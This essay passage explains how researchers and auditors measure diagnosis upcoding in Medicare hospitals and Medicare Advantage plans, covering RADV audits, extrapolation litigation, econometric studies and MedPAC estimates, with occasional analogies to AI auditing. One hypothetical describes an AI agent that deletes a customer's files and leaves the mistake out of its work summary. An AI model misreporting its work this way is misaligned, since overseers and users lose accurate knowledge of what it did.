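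Researchers can measure changes in coding directly by rereading medical records. *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index is DRG Creep?* (Carter, Newhouse and Relles, 1990) used a re-abstracted, nationally representative sample of 7,887 Medicare charts to explain the rise in the index between 1986 and 1987. About two-thirds of the rise was a true change in the complexity of cases. Most of the rest came from more complete coding, and some came from changes to the Grouper, the program that turns a patient's codes into a DRG. The researchers concluded that most of the extra $1 billion Medicare paid hospitals appeared justified.

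The following year looked worse, as Medicare's case-mix index rose by about 3.3 percent between 1987 and 1988, which cost the program $1.5 billion. In *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?*, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991) found that true change in case mix explained only half of the rise, and that hospitals had changed their coding relative to a consistent standard.

Separating the causes of the rise requires several averages of the same stays. The table below sets the hospitals' index for 1987 to 100. The total rise of 3.3 and the finding that half of it was a true increase match the 1991 study, but the other numbers are invented.

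| Whose codes | Grouper version | 1987 stays | 1988 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1987 | 100.00 | 103.00 |
| Hospitals | 1988 | not needed | 103.30 |
| Independent coders | 1987 | 101.00 | 102.65 |

True change is the 1.65-point rise in the independent coders' average, from 101.00 to 102.65. The coders used the same standard and software version for both years, so the difference must come from the patients or their records.

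Coding change is the movement of the hospitals relative to the independent coders. In 1987 the hospitals were 1.00 point below them, and in 1988 they were 0.35 above, a shift of 1.35. Software change is what happens when the same 1988 codes go through the new Grouper instead of the old one, which adds 0.30. The three parts make up the whole rise:

3.30 = 1.65 (true change) + 1.35 (coding change) + 0.30 (software change)

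In this example, most of the coding change is correction rather than upcoding. The hospitals had been leaving out diagnoses that the records supported. Of the 1.35-point change, 1 point brought them up to the independent coders' level, and the other 0.35 went beyond it. An index can therefore rise while coding becomes more accurate, which is one way to reconcile the falling error rates in Hsia's audits with the continued rise in case mix.

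DRG 296 also shows how a software change can affect grouping. Until fiscal 1988, being over 69 counted as a complication in this group. Medicare then dropped the rule, so a dehydrated 75-year-old with the same codes could be assigned to a different group. The change may also have affected coding, since hospitals now had more reason to look for a real complication to report.

This method holds the coders constant but not how much doctors write down. If doctors record more of what they see, independent coders will find more in the later records, and the increase will be counted as patients truly becoming sicker. The findings of two-thirds and one-half may therefore overstate how much sicker the patients had become.

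The same arithmetic would work for an AI audit. Suppose a chatbot's recorded rate of privacy failures doubles in the same year that the auditor switches to a new judge model and a new version of the taxonomy. The auditor could have one judge relabel samples from both years under one version of the taxonomy, which would show how much of the increase came from the chatbot. This requires keeping the old transcripts as well as the counts.

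### How Medicare audits private plans

The Medicare Advantage equivalent is risk adjustment data validation (RADV), which tests whether medical records support the diagnoses a plan submitted. CMS's *Payment Year 2021 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) sets out a recent version. Payments in 2021 depended on diagnoses from 2020, so plans must find records about six years old.

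CMS begins with members who were in the plan throughout 2020 and had at least one HCC, leaving out some groups, such as people in hospice care. It then uses models to predict how much an audit would lower each member's risk score, and keeps only those in the top quarter across all plans. From the plan's remaining members, it draws a random sample of 35, 50, 100 or 200, depending on how many there are.

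The plan needs one valid record for each HCC, meaning a legible, signed and dated note of a face-to-face visit with a qualified provider during 2020. Video visits count for most of that year. If an outpatient note lacks a signature, the provider can sign a statement taking responsibility for it. Certified coders then apply the usual ICD-10-CM guidelines. If a record fails to support an HCC, a second coder reviews it, and a third settles any disagreement.

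RADV differs from the hospital studies in two ways that favor the plan. Hsia's auditors obtained complete records, but in RADV the plan chooses what to send, up to two records per HCC on average. If one note mentions heart failure and five others give no sign of it, the plan can send only that one. In addition, a second coder reviews only the codes that the first coder rejected, so a code that the first coder wrongly accepted stays accepted.

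If coders find a condition that the plan never reported, CMS gives the plan credit only when the condition belongs to the same hierarchy as one under audit, and an audit can never lead to an extra payment. RADV therefore can't show whether a plan's errors cancel out, as coding errors roughly did for DRG 296 in 1988.

The size of the bill depends on extrapolation. CMS calculates the average fall in risk score among the sampled members and multiplies it by the sum of the plan's base rates for everyone in the pool:

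estimated overpayment = average fall in risk score × sum of base rates in the pool

Suppose a plan has 10,000 members in the pool, each with a base rate of $12,000 a year. CMS samples 100 of them, and their scores fall by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The overpayment is $120,000 for the sampled members and $12 million for the whole pool.

CMS would extrapolate only if the lower end of a 90 percent confidence interval for the average fall were above zero. Here the lower end is about 0.05, so CMS would extrapolate, and it would base the bill on the average. If it used the lower end instead, which is the more cautious practice, the plan would owe about $6 million.

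### The court case over extrapolation

For many years CMS recovered only the errors it found in the sample, and the amounts were small. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026) recounts that CMS first proposed extrapolating from the sample in 2010. Some insurers objected that nobody had audited the traditional Medicare data behind the payment formula, and that the payment for each condition might therefore be too low. To satisfy them, CMS added a concession in 2012 called the fee-for-service adjuster, which would have let plans keep part of the money for unsupported codes.

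CMS never applied the adjuster in a completed audit. A study it commissioned concluded that errors in the traditional data had no systematic effect on payments to plans, and in 2018 CMS proposed to extrapolate without an adjuster. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023) adopted this proposal, starting with payments for 2018.

Humana, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, sued, and in September 2025 a federal district court in Texas vacated the rule. Medicare law requires a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one. The proposal had relied largely on the study, but the final rule relied on a legal argument that "actuarial equivalence", the requirement that Medicare pay plans what the same members would cost in traditional Medicare, does not apply to audits. The court held that insurers could not reasonably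 have anticipated this argument. It did not decide whether extrapolation is sound or whether plans are owed an adjuster.

The government appealed in November 2025. It argues that the test applies to what a rule does, not the reasons for it, and both versions of the rule excluded the adjuster. America's Health Insurance Plans and Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (2026), trade associations that filed a brief supporting Humana, reply that insurers spent their comments attacking the study because it was the main reason CMS had given.

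The appeal was still pending in September 2026, according to *CMS opened PY2024 RADV audits built to extrapolate* (2026), an article by HCC Buddy, a company that sells coding tools. CMS designs its audits so that it can calculate extrapolated amounts. For now, it intends to collect only what plans owe for the sampled members, but it reserves the right to collect the rest later if the law allows.

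### Are the insurers right?

Insurers still object mainly that unsupported codes in traditional Medicare lower the formula's payment for each condition, so a plan that keeps only its documented codes is underpaid. Extrapolation would extend that shortfall to many more members.

CMS and the Justice Department reply that a plan has no claim to any of the payment for an undocumented diagnosis, because that payment was never due. A federal appeals court in Washington reasoned similarly in 2021 about a different rule, which requires plans to refund overpayments they discover themselves. The court also found it implausible that unsupported codes in traditional Medicare significantly depress payments to plans. Another reply is that Congress has ordered CMS to cut plans' risk scores by at least 5.9 percent because their coding makes payments too high. That order is hard to reconcile with the idea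 that Congress wanted to compensate plans for payments that are too low.

The insurers answer that the 5.9 percent cut corrects for how completely plans code, while the adjuster would correct for how accurately doctors code in traditional Medicare. These are different problems, since a group of patients can have both many missing diagnoses and some false ones. The insurers also point out that the Washington court called audits of whole contracts materially different from the refunds it was considering.

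CMS's objection that an adjuster would unfairly correct payments only for audited plans is also weaker than it first appears. On the insurers' theory, unaudited plans don't need correcting, because the money for their own unsupported codes makes up for the low prices. If the theory is right, fixing the prices for everyone is still probably the better remedy, particularly once CMS audits nearly every plan.

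Whether the prices need fixing is an empirical question. Commenters criticized the CMS study for faulty comparisons and an inappropriate sample size, among other things, and the 2023 rule didn't rely on it. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has suggested that CMS audit traditional Medicare's codes the same way it audits the plans' codes and compare the error rates. That seems reasonable, given how much money depends on the answer.

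The insurers' second objection is to the scale of extrapolation. They cite an inspector general's audit of MMM Healthcare, a Medicare Advantage insurer, in which about $165,000 of overpayments in the sample became an estimated $59 million for the contract, a ratio of more than 350 to 1. The ratio proves little, because sampling one member in 350 always produces a multiplier of about that size, and a small sample can describe a large population, as an opinion poll of 1,000 people can describe a country. Extrapolation would be a problem if the sample were not random or the margin of error were very wide. Medicare has used sampling and extrapolation in its traditional program for decades, and courts have upheld the practice.

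### Auditing every eligible contract

The delays in RADV have been as important as the legal dispute. In the memo *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, Ferraina (2026), the acting head of CMS's audit group, says the last significant recovery came from the audit of 2007 payments. The audits of 2011 to 2013 found that 5 to 8 percent of payments were overpayments, and CMS was only about to start collecting them in January 2026. It published the results for 2014 and 2015 that March, according to its list of audit documents (CMS, 2026). A plan deciding how aggressively to code in 2015 had little reason to worry about repaying a few sampled errors a decade later.

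In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit all eligible contracts and finish the audits for 2018 through 2024 on a faster schedule. It cut the time insurers had to send records from five months to three and the maximum number of records per HCC from five to two. After insurers complained, it restored the five-month deadline and agreed to start a new round of audits only about every three months, but it kept the two-record limit. For 2020 it selected 471 contracts. CMS also plans to give its coders an AI tool, though certified human coders are to make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding.

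On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed further changes to RADV as part of a broader rule against health care fraud. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports CMS's estimate that the changes could bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Most attention has gone to other parts of the rule. *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026) describes one of them, the power to bar providers from Medicare if they are suspected of fraud.

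The $9 billion is a forecast of collections under a rule that is not yet in force. CMS expected the 2023 rule to affect nearly $5 billion over a decade, but it made that estimate before it decided to audit every eligible contract. Federal estimates of plans' yearly overpayments for unsupported diagnoses range from just over $10 billion to about $17 billion, so CMS would have to recover a large share of them to collect $9 billion. A new rule with its own public comment period might avoid the procedural flaw that the Texas court found, whatever happens in the appeal.

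### What a targeted sample can show

The inspector general's office audits plans separately from CMS. In September 2026 it released audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, which belong to the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* that the audits found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

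Whether such a total shows how often these insurers' codes are wrong depends on which members the auditors sampled from. If auditors look only at, say, members with a stroke code from a doctor's office and no hospital stay, they will find a high error rate, which will be a good estimate for those members but not for others.

CMS's own targeting raises the same issue. Suppose a plan has 100,000 members, the prediction models put 25,000 of them in the pool, and 30 percent of those have an unsupported diagnosis. If the rate among the other 75,000 is 5 percent, the rate for the whole plan is about 11 percent. An auditor who reported 30 percent as the plan's error rate would overstate it by a factor of nearly three. The auditor could still extrapolate the finding to the 25,000, because the sample represents them.

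Error rates from different years are hard to compare for the same reason. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that CMS sampled from the 10% of members with the highest predicted error for 2018 and 2019, and from the top 25% for 2020. The wider pool would probably make the error rate lower in 2020 than in 2019 even if no plan changed its coding.

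Targeting makes sense for recovering money, because an auditor with 200 records to read will find more errors in records that are likely to contain them. For the same reason, it makes sense for an AI auditor to concentrate on the prompts most likely to cause a failure. But measuring how often a system fails in ordinary use, or whether it has improved, also requires a random sample of ordinary use.

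### Evidence from insiders

Some of the largest cases began with whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and receive a share of what the government recovers. *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the Justice Department continues to step up its use of the act against alleged fraud in Medicare Advantage.

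In January 2026, affiliates of the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after visits, sometimes long afterward. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

If the allegations were true, RADV would have been a poor way to discover the practice, because an auditor who received one of these records might have found a signed note from a real visit with the diagnosis written in it. Someone inside the organization could see the emails, the targets and the pressure on doctors. Another whistleblower case concerned chart reviews that added diagnoses but never removed any, a pattern that no single record would reveal. But such cases arise only when someone comes forward, so they don't show how common the practices are.

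### When the record itself is wrong

Re-abstraction tests whether the note supports the code, not whether the note is true or whether the condition affected the patient's care. If the doctor of the 78-year-old with pneumonia exaggerated by writing "acute respiratory failure", the audit will uphold the code, however many coders read the record. It will also uphold a diagnosis that a plan found only by searching old charts, or one supported by a note that an AI tool wrote, as long as the record meets the formal requirements.

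Auditors can also reject a correct diagnosis. A member may have had diabetes for twenty years, but if the plan cannot find a valid note from the right year, the code counts as unsupported. An unsupported diagnosis is therefore not necessarily false, and estimates of unsupported payments don't measure how much Medicare paid for illnesses that members didn't have.

These errors can remain even when coders agree perfectly, so an AI auditor should not treat agreement between judges as proof that a category is right. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files by mistake and then leaves this out of its work summary. If the auditor gives three judges only the summary, all three may put the job under "completed without incident". To find the mistake, the auditor would need a record that the agent did not write, such as the file system's log.

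## Statistical studies of coding patterns in claims data

Rereading records is slow, and auditors can only work with what the doctor wrote. Economists have instead studied the claims, which cover every hospital stay that Medicare pays for. They estimate what the codes would have been if payment had no influence on them and compare that with what hospitals and plans reported, so their findings depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

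### A change in hospital prices

The rule that being over 69 counted as a complication applied to about 95 pairs of payment groups, not just to DRG 296. Each pair had a higher-paying group for patients with complications and a lower-paying one for the rest. When Medicare dropped the rule in fiscal 1988, older patients without complications moved to the lower-paying groups. The average cost of the patients who remained in the higher-paying groups rose, and Medicare raised those groups' payment weights to match. The gap between the two payments widened a lot in some pairs and very little in others.

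Leemore Dafny used this as a natural experiment in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005). If hospitals code to raise their payments, the share of patients with a complication code should have risen fastest in the pairs whose payment gap widened most. In an invented example, half of the patients under 70 in each of two pairs start with a complication code. (The rule for this age group did not change.) In the first pair, the gap grows by $1,500 and the share with a code rises to 58 percent. In the second, the gap stays the same and the share rises to 53 percent. Sicker patients or better records everywhere could explain a rise of 3 points in both pairs, but the extra 5 points in the first pair appeared only where the price changed.

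Dafny found that hospitals shifted patients toward the codes with the largest price increases, and that for-profit hospitals did so most. The method assumes that, without the price changes, complications would have grown equally fast in pairs of codes with large and small changes. That would be wrong if patients happened to become sicker in just the pairs where the price rose, but sicker patients would be expected to receive more intensive treatment, and these patients did not. More complete coding is harder to rule out, because a larger price gap also gives a hospital more reason to record a true complication that it used to leave out.

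### Pneumonia and hospital ownership

Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner compared nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004). They studied pneumonia, where the choice of code can move a patient from a "simple pneumonia" group to a much better-paid group for more serious respiratory infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the best-paid group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at hospitals that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at hospitals that converted from nonprofit to for-profit.

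The comparison assumes that the mix of pneumonia patients changed in the same way at all these hospitals. It may have changed differently at for-profit hospitals, which serve different areas and may attract different patients. The hospitals that converted are better evidence because each has the same building and mostly the same neighborhood before and after. However, a new owner can also change which patients a hospital admits.

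Nonprofit hospitals also moved more patients into the highest-paying group if they had more for-profit competitors. If they were copying those competitors, the difference between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals understates how much the profit motive affected coding overall. The study does not establish which type coded more accurately. For-profit hospitals may have exaggerated diagnoses, or nonprofit hospitals may have been slow to claim money that the rules allowed them.

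### The growth of severe cases after 2011

Neither of these studies covers the severity-graded groups Medicare uses now. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) examined almost 38 million stays at 553 hospitals in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. Stays at the highest severity level rose from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019, a 41 percent increase, while the average length of stay remained at 4.9 days.

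Crespin and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each of 239 base payment groups to predict whether a stay would have the highest severity level, based on the hospital and the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, earlier illnesses and length of stay. They then applied the patterns of an early year to the patients of later years to estimate how many stays would have had the highest severity level if hospitals had not changed how they code. They predicted 19.4 per 1,000 for 2019, an increase of 13 percent.

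unexplained share = (24.2 − 19.4) / (24.2 − 17.2) = 4.8 / 7.0, or about two-thirds

They put the cost of the unexplained part at $14.6 billion in 2019 across all insurers, of which Medicare paid $4.6 billion.

The two-thirds figure assumes that the model captures every real change in patients' health. Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not, so they call the figure an upper bound. I doubt that it is strictly one, because their measure of earlier illnesses also comes from diagnosis codes. That measure rose by 14 percent between 2011 and 2015 and by 19 percent between 2016 and 2019. If part of that rise was heavier coding, the model's inputs overstated how sick patients were, and it predicted too many severe stays. The switch to ICD-10 also left a gap in the series, which they filled by assuming that upcoding did not change between 2015 and 2016.

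The Federation of American Hospitals, which represents for-profit hospitals, objects that the study overlooks a change in where patients receive care. In *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, May points out that healthier patients are increasingly treated without being admitted, so those still admitted are sicker on average. May calls recording this "correct coding". Outpatient care's share of hospital revenue did grow by at least 6 percentage points during the study period.

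Moving mild cases to outpatient clinics can explain why severe cases make up a larger share of stays, but not why there are more of them per resident. If a town has 10 severe and 30 mild admissions a year, and half of the mild ones move to outpatient clinics, the severe share rises from 25 to 40 percent, but the town still has 10 severe admissions. Severe admissions in the five states rose by 41 percent, so something else must also have happened.

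May's point does weaken the two-thirds estimate. When mild cases leave, the remaining patients are sicker than expected from their age and medical history, so the model predicts too few severe stays among them. The true effect of coding could be smaller than 4.8 per 1,000 if the population also became sicker in ways the model did not capture.

Between 2016 and 2019, the share of simple pneumonia stays with a code for acute respiratory failure with low oxygen rose from 9.0 to 16.7 percent. Recording this diagnosis nearly doubled the payment for the 78-year-old woman in the earlier example. In the heart failure group, one code for a sudden worsening of a specific type of heart failure rose from 2.7 to 20.6 percent of stays. This condition is very unlikely to have become more than seven times as common in three years. But CMS and NCHS published guidance in 2017 on how to code the type of heart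 failure, so many of the new codes may have been correct.

Crespin and colleagues could not tell which stays hospitals had upcoded, or how much of the increase was fraud. They cite other researchers' estimate that Medicare's routine error testing detected about $650 million a year of fraudulent upcoding in hospital and related care. This suggests that fraud was the smaller part of the increase, although such testing misses the same cases that other audits of medical records miss.

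### Following the same people in private plans

Researchers can compare private Medicare Advantage plans with traditional Medicare, though coding in traditional Medicare is far from complete. *Measuring Coding Intensity in the Medicare Advantage Program* (Kronick and Welch, 2014) cites an old MedPAC finding that only 61 percent of people with a quadriplegia code in one year had one the next. Quadriplegia seldom goes away, so in most of the other cases doctors had probably just not written the diagnosis on a claim.

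Kronick and Welch found that private plans' average risk score rose from 90 percent of the traditional Medicare average in 2004 to 109 percent in 2013. The plans might have attracted sicker people, their members' health might have worsened faster, or the plans might have coded more diagnoses. To separate these explanations, they looked at "stayers", people who remained in the same part of Medicare for two consecutive years. Stayers' scores rise every year because people age, but the average yearly increase was 0.088 in traditional Medicare and 0.120 in private plans.

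Over the whole period the plans' average score grew by 0.021 a year more than the traditional average. Kronick and Welch divided this into the effect of stayers and the effect of people joining, leaving, dying or switching:

0.021 = 0.024 (stayers) − 0.003 (everyone else)

Changes in who belonged to the plans therefore explain none of the growth. The remaining assumption is that similar people's health worsens at the same rate in both parts of Medicare. Kronick and Welch checked this against two kinds of evidence that do not depend on claims. Death rates fell somewhat faster in private plans than in traditional Medicare. Based on a survey of self-reported health and past illnesses, plan members' expected costs stayed at about 96 percent of those for people in traditional Medicare. Neither result suggests that plan members were becoming relatively sicker.

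The growth in stayers' scores varied widely between contracts. A contract is a set of plans that one insurer runs under a single agreement with Medicare. Between 2004 and 2011, stayers' scores grew no faster than in traditional Medicare in fourteen contracts, and grew by at least 0.59 more than in traditional Medicare in four others. Each group accounted for about a tenth of the members in the comparison. The table shows how often people had certain diagnoses.

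| Condition | Fastest-growing contracts, 2004 | Fastest-growing contracts, 2012 | All private plans, 2012 | Traditional Medicare, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or alcohol dependence | 0.5% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Diabetes with kidney or circulation problems | 2.5% | 20.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Kidney failure | 2.7% | 38.2% | 14.6% | 9.9% |
| Nerve damage (polyneuropathy) | 3.3% | 20.1% | 10.1% | 6.5% |

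Kronick and Welch picked these contracts because their scores had grown fastest, so large increases are unsurprising. The type of diagnosis is more informative than the size of the increases. Doctors have a lot of discretion over whether to record alcohol dependence or early kidney disease, but little over whether to record a hip fracture or a heart attack. For hip fractures and heart attacks, these contracts had rates similar to or lower than those in traditional Medicare. If their members really had become so much sicker, one would expect more heart attacks too.

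Kronick and Welch note that high coding intensity does not show whether private plans record too much or traditional Medicare too little. Another possibility is that plans were only catching up in the early years, when they were new to reporting diagnoses from doctors' offices. That fits the low starting point of 90 percent, but not the growing gap between stayers in the last years of the study.

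### Separating coding from health by comparing markets

Following stayers leaves out people who switch between private plans and traditional Medicare. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton included them in *Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment* (2020) by averaging the risk scores of everyone on Medicare in a county, across both types of coverage. Switching leaves the county with the same people and the same diseases, however healthy or sick the switchers are, so the average score should change only if private plans code differently than traditional Medicare does.

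In an invented county with 1,000 people on Medicare, 200 are in private plans in the first year and 400 in a later year. The scores are those everyone would have under traditional coding.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people in private plans | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average score of people in traditional Medicare | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| County average with equal coding | 1.000 | 1.000 |
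| County average if plans code 10 percent higher | 1.016 | 1.034 |

Both groups look sicker in the later year, although nobody's health has changed. The people who moved were sicker than the earlier plan members but healthier than the people they left behind, so their move raised both averages. A researcher who looked only at the plans' scores would mistake this for worse health or heavier coding. The move doesn't affect the county average, which stays at 1.000 when coding is equal.

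If private plans code 10 percent higher, a 20-percentage-point rise in the private share raises the county's average score by 0.018. Dividing 0.018 by 0.20 gives 0.09, which is 10 percent of 0.90, the average score of the people who moved to private plans. The slope of the county average against the private share therefore measures the difference in coding, even though the people who moved were healthier than average.

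Geruso and Layton studied counties across the country between 2006 and 2011, when enrollment in private Medicare plans grew much faster in some places than in others. They concluded that people in private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

The method assumes that private enrollment did not grow fastest where people's health was worsening fastest. The timing of changes in risk scores provides a way to check this assumption. A risk score uses diagnoses from the year before, so people who join a plan bring their old codes with them, and heavier coding should raise the county's average risk score only a year later. Geruso and Layton found that delay, which there would be no particular reason to expect if sicker populations had been the cause.

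Doctors who learn to record more diagnoses for a private plan may also record more for their traditional Medicare patients. The county average would then rise by more than the difference between the two groups.

An AI auditor who compares two chatbots has a similar problem, because the chatbots have different users. The auditor could look at regions where many users switched from one chatbot to the other and check whether the total number of recorded failures changed. But a change in the total would not be enough to show that the two developers classify failures differently. A person's existing diseases do not depend on their insurer, whereas one chatbot may really fail more often than the other.

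### MedPAC's current estimate

MedPAC used to follow the growth of risk scores over time, somewhat as Kronick and Welch did. A presentation by MedPAC (2023) compared two versions of that approach, which put private plans' relative growth by 2021 at 10.8 and 13.2 percent. It also introduced the method that MedPAC uses now, the demographic estimate of coding intensity (DECI). This compares average scores at one point in time:

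DECI ratio = (private plans' average risk score / traditional average risk score) ÷ (the same ratio for scores that use no diagnoses)

The second ratio uses scores built only from demographic facts that plans can't easily alter, such as age, sex and eligibility for Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. If plan members have an average risk score of 1.08 and an average demographic score of 0.98, and people in traditional Medicare average 1.00 on both, the ratio is 1.08 / 0.98, or 1.102. The method attributes the whole difference of about 10 percent to coding.

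The method's central assumption is therefore that plan members are as sick as people in traditional Medicare with the same demographics. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a research poster that the method attributes higher scores to coding "rather than worse health acuity or complexity". If plan members in the example were 2 percent sicker than their demographics suggest, coding would explain 8 percent, and if they were 3 percent healthier, it would explain almost 14 percent.

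In March 2026 MedPAC projected that private plans' risk scores for the year would be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. CMS has never cut the plans' scores by more than the required 5.9 percent. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, an article from a health insurance research center at Georgetown University, gives the unrounded estimate as 10.3 percent. The cut applies to the raised score, so the remainder is

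1.103 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.038

or about 4 percent. Removing the entire difference would take a cut of 9.3 percent, because 1.103 × 0.907 is about 1.

MedPAC expects Medicare to pay private plans $615 billion, which is $76 billion more than it would spend on the same people in the traditional program. Coding accounts for $22 billion of this difference, or about 4 percent of the $539 billion that traditional Medicare would spend. The largest part, $57 billion, comes from favorable selection, which means that people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. Without these two effects, private plans would have cost $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

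Coding intensity varies widely among insurers. In 2024, the latest year with actual risk scores, it averaged 14 percent. Eight organizations coded more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare, while 16 percent of members were in plans that coded less heavily than CMS's cut to risk scores allows for. With the current cut, a plan that codes 20 percent higher than traditional Medicare is still paid about 13 percent too much, while one that codes 2 percent higher is paid about 4 percent too little.

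Other researchers have found a similar spread. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates that coding intensity averaged 8.4 percent in 2014, ranging from 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers and from 1.1 to 22.2 percent among the twenty largest contracts. The variation may arise partly because some plans search harder for diagnoses than others. In a comment letter to CMS, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures (2026) cites MedPAC's finding that chart reviews and health risk assessments cause about half of coding intensity and much of the variation between plans.

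### The 2026 dispute

Insurers have attacked these estimates for years, and in January 2026 four CMS officials published a paper that seemed to support their criticism. It estimated the remaining effect of coding, after the 5.9 percent cut, at only 1.5 to 2 percent. Two months later, in the memo *MedPAC - with a grain of salt*, Buck (2026) compared this figure with MedPAC's previous estimate of 10 percent and argued that the paper raised serious questions about MedPAC's methodology. Buck works for the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for Medicare Advantage.

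However, the two figures describe different payment rules. MedPAC's 10 percent was for the older version of the risk formula. The CMS officials used 2022 data to calculate what would have happened if V28, the revised version that CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026, had already applied. *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Steven Lieberman and Paul Ginsburg, Health Affairs Forefront, 2026, republished by the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center) reports that they also used MedPAC's DECI method. Their result is therefore unlikely to discredit that method.

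The closer comparison is with MedPAC's 4 percent for 2026, when V28 applies in full. KFF considers the two results consistent, because coding intensity tends to grow and MedPAC's figure includes four more years of growth. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) adds that the CMS paper assumes insurers do not respond to the new formula. If insurers learn which of the remaining codes pay best, V28 will save less than the CMS paper suggests.

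MedPAC estimates that V28 lowered coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. If coding had not grown since 2024, subtracting the last two reductions from that year's 14 percent would leave about 8.2 percent. After the 5.9 percent cut, that would be about 1.8 percent, which is within the CMS officials' range. MedPAC projects a figure about 2 points higher, which implies that it expects coding to have grown by roughly 1 point a year since 2024. That is less than the 1.6 points a year that Kronick and Welch found when they applied an earlier revision of the formula to the years 2004 to 2013. Actual risk scores for 2025 and 2026 will show whether MedPAC's forecast was right.

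The trade association AHIP argues in *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS rejected MedPAC's estimates by keeping the minimum cut for 2026 when it could have imposed a larger one. This is weak evidence about coding, because an agency can have many reasons not to cut payments further to plans that cover more than half of its beneficiaries.

A study by the data company Inovalon, with support from AHIP, poses a more serious challenge. Inovalon looked at people's health before they joined Medicare, when no Medicare plan could have influenced their codes. It compared 10,287 people who joined private plans at 65 with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare, and concluded that the plans attract people who cost more than average. If that were true of members in general, DECI's central assumption would be wrong, and MedPAC would be attributing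 the effects of real illness to coding.

Lieberman and Ginsburg call the approach innovative but doubt that the result applies more widely. The study covers only people who had continuous insurance for the three years before they turned 65, joined a plan within three months of their birthday, and stayed for two years. It leaves out people who joined later or qualified through disability, among others. Another Inovalon study found even more favorable selection among people who joined at 65 than MedPAC did. Ginsburg was MedPAC's vice chair until 2022, so he is not a neutral judge, but these are fair points about the sample.

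Several of the critics also object to MedPAC's reliance on traditional claims. A report by FTI Consulting, supported by two insurers' associations, says the estimates of favorable selection need data from the plans themselves. Lieberman and Ginsburg reply that these data, the plans' records of visits and treatments, are still too incomplete to compare with traditional claims. Researchers have begun to use them anyway. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (2026) reaches a different estimate from MedPAC's. It attributes part of the difference to MedPAC's assumption that, once members are grouped by the year they joined and whether they died or survived, those who switched from traditional Medicare are representative of those who never did.

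Better data could settle these disagreements. Researchers could measure members' health without relying on plans' coding, fill the gaps in the plans' records, and track how quickly coding grows under V28. Each percentage point is worth about $5 billion a year, so if plan members were 2 percent sicker than their demographics suggest, MedPAC's $22 billion figure would shrink by about half.

Other disagreements are about what to compare, and more data won't resolve them. The Better Medicare Alliance and the Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, want an assessment that includes the extra benefits and other features of private plans. MedPAC measures only how much more Medicare spends when someone joins a plan. Dental coverage may be worth having, but it does not lower that figure. The Healthcare Leadership Council also complains that a new method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate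 of overpayments for 2024 without any change in the program. Much of the increase came from including favorable selection, so the old and new totals measured different things. Pifer Parduhn's *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event* (2026) reports that Amol Navathe, who chairs MedPAC, defended its work at a Better Medicare Alliance forum in September.

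Both sides also tend to overlook the choice of standard. MedPAC compares plans' coding with traditional Medicare's, which is incomplete. This is the right comparison for payment because the prices are based on traditional Medicare's codes, but it means that "10 percent higher" is not an error rate. Testing whether diagnoses are true would require comparing both with patients' actual health, which might show that some plans that code heavily are more accurate than traditional Medicare.

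### From an excess to a false code

Studies using different methods agree fairly well that private plans code more heavily than traditional Medicare. Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments* describes another study, which covered 697 contracts. It distinguished between diagnoses that plans kept reporting from year to year and those they newly added, and estimated the extra payments at $33 billion in 2021. The evidence on hospitals is similar, with codes shifting toward higher payment when prices changed and at hospitals with a stronger profit motive.

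However, the claims rarely show which diagnoses are wrong. In 2012, a 10,000-member plan in the fastest-growing group would have had about 810 members with a code for drug or alcohol dependence, compared with 120 among the same number of people in traditional Medicare. Some of the extra 690 people may never have had the condition, and others may have had it for years without a doctor recording it. They are mixed in with the 120 people expected to have a code, some of whose codes may also be false.

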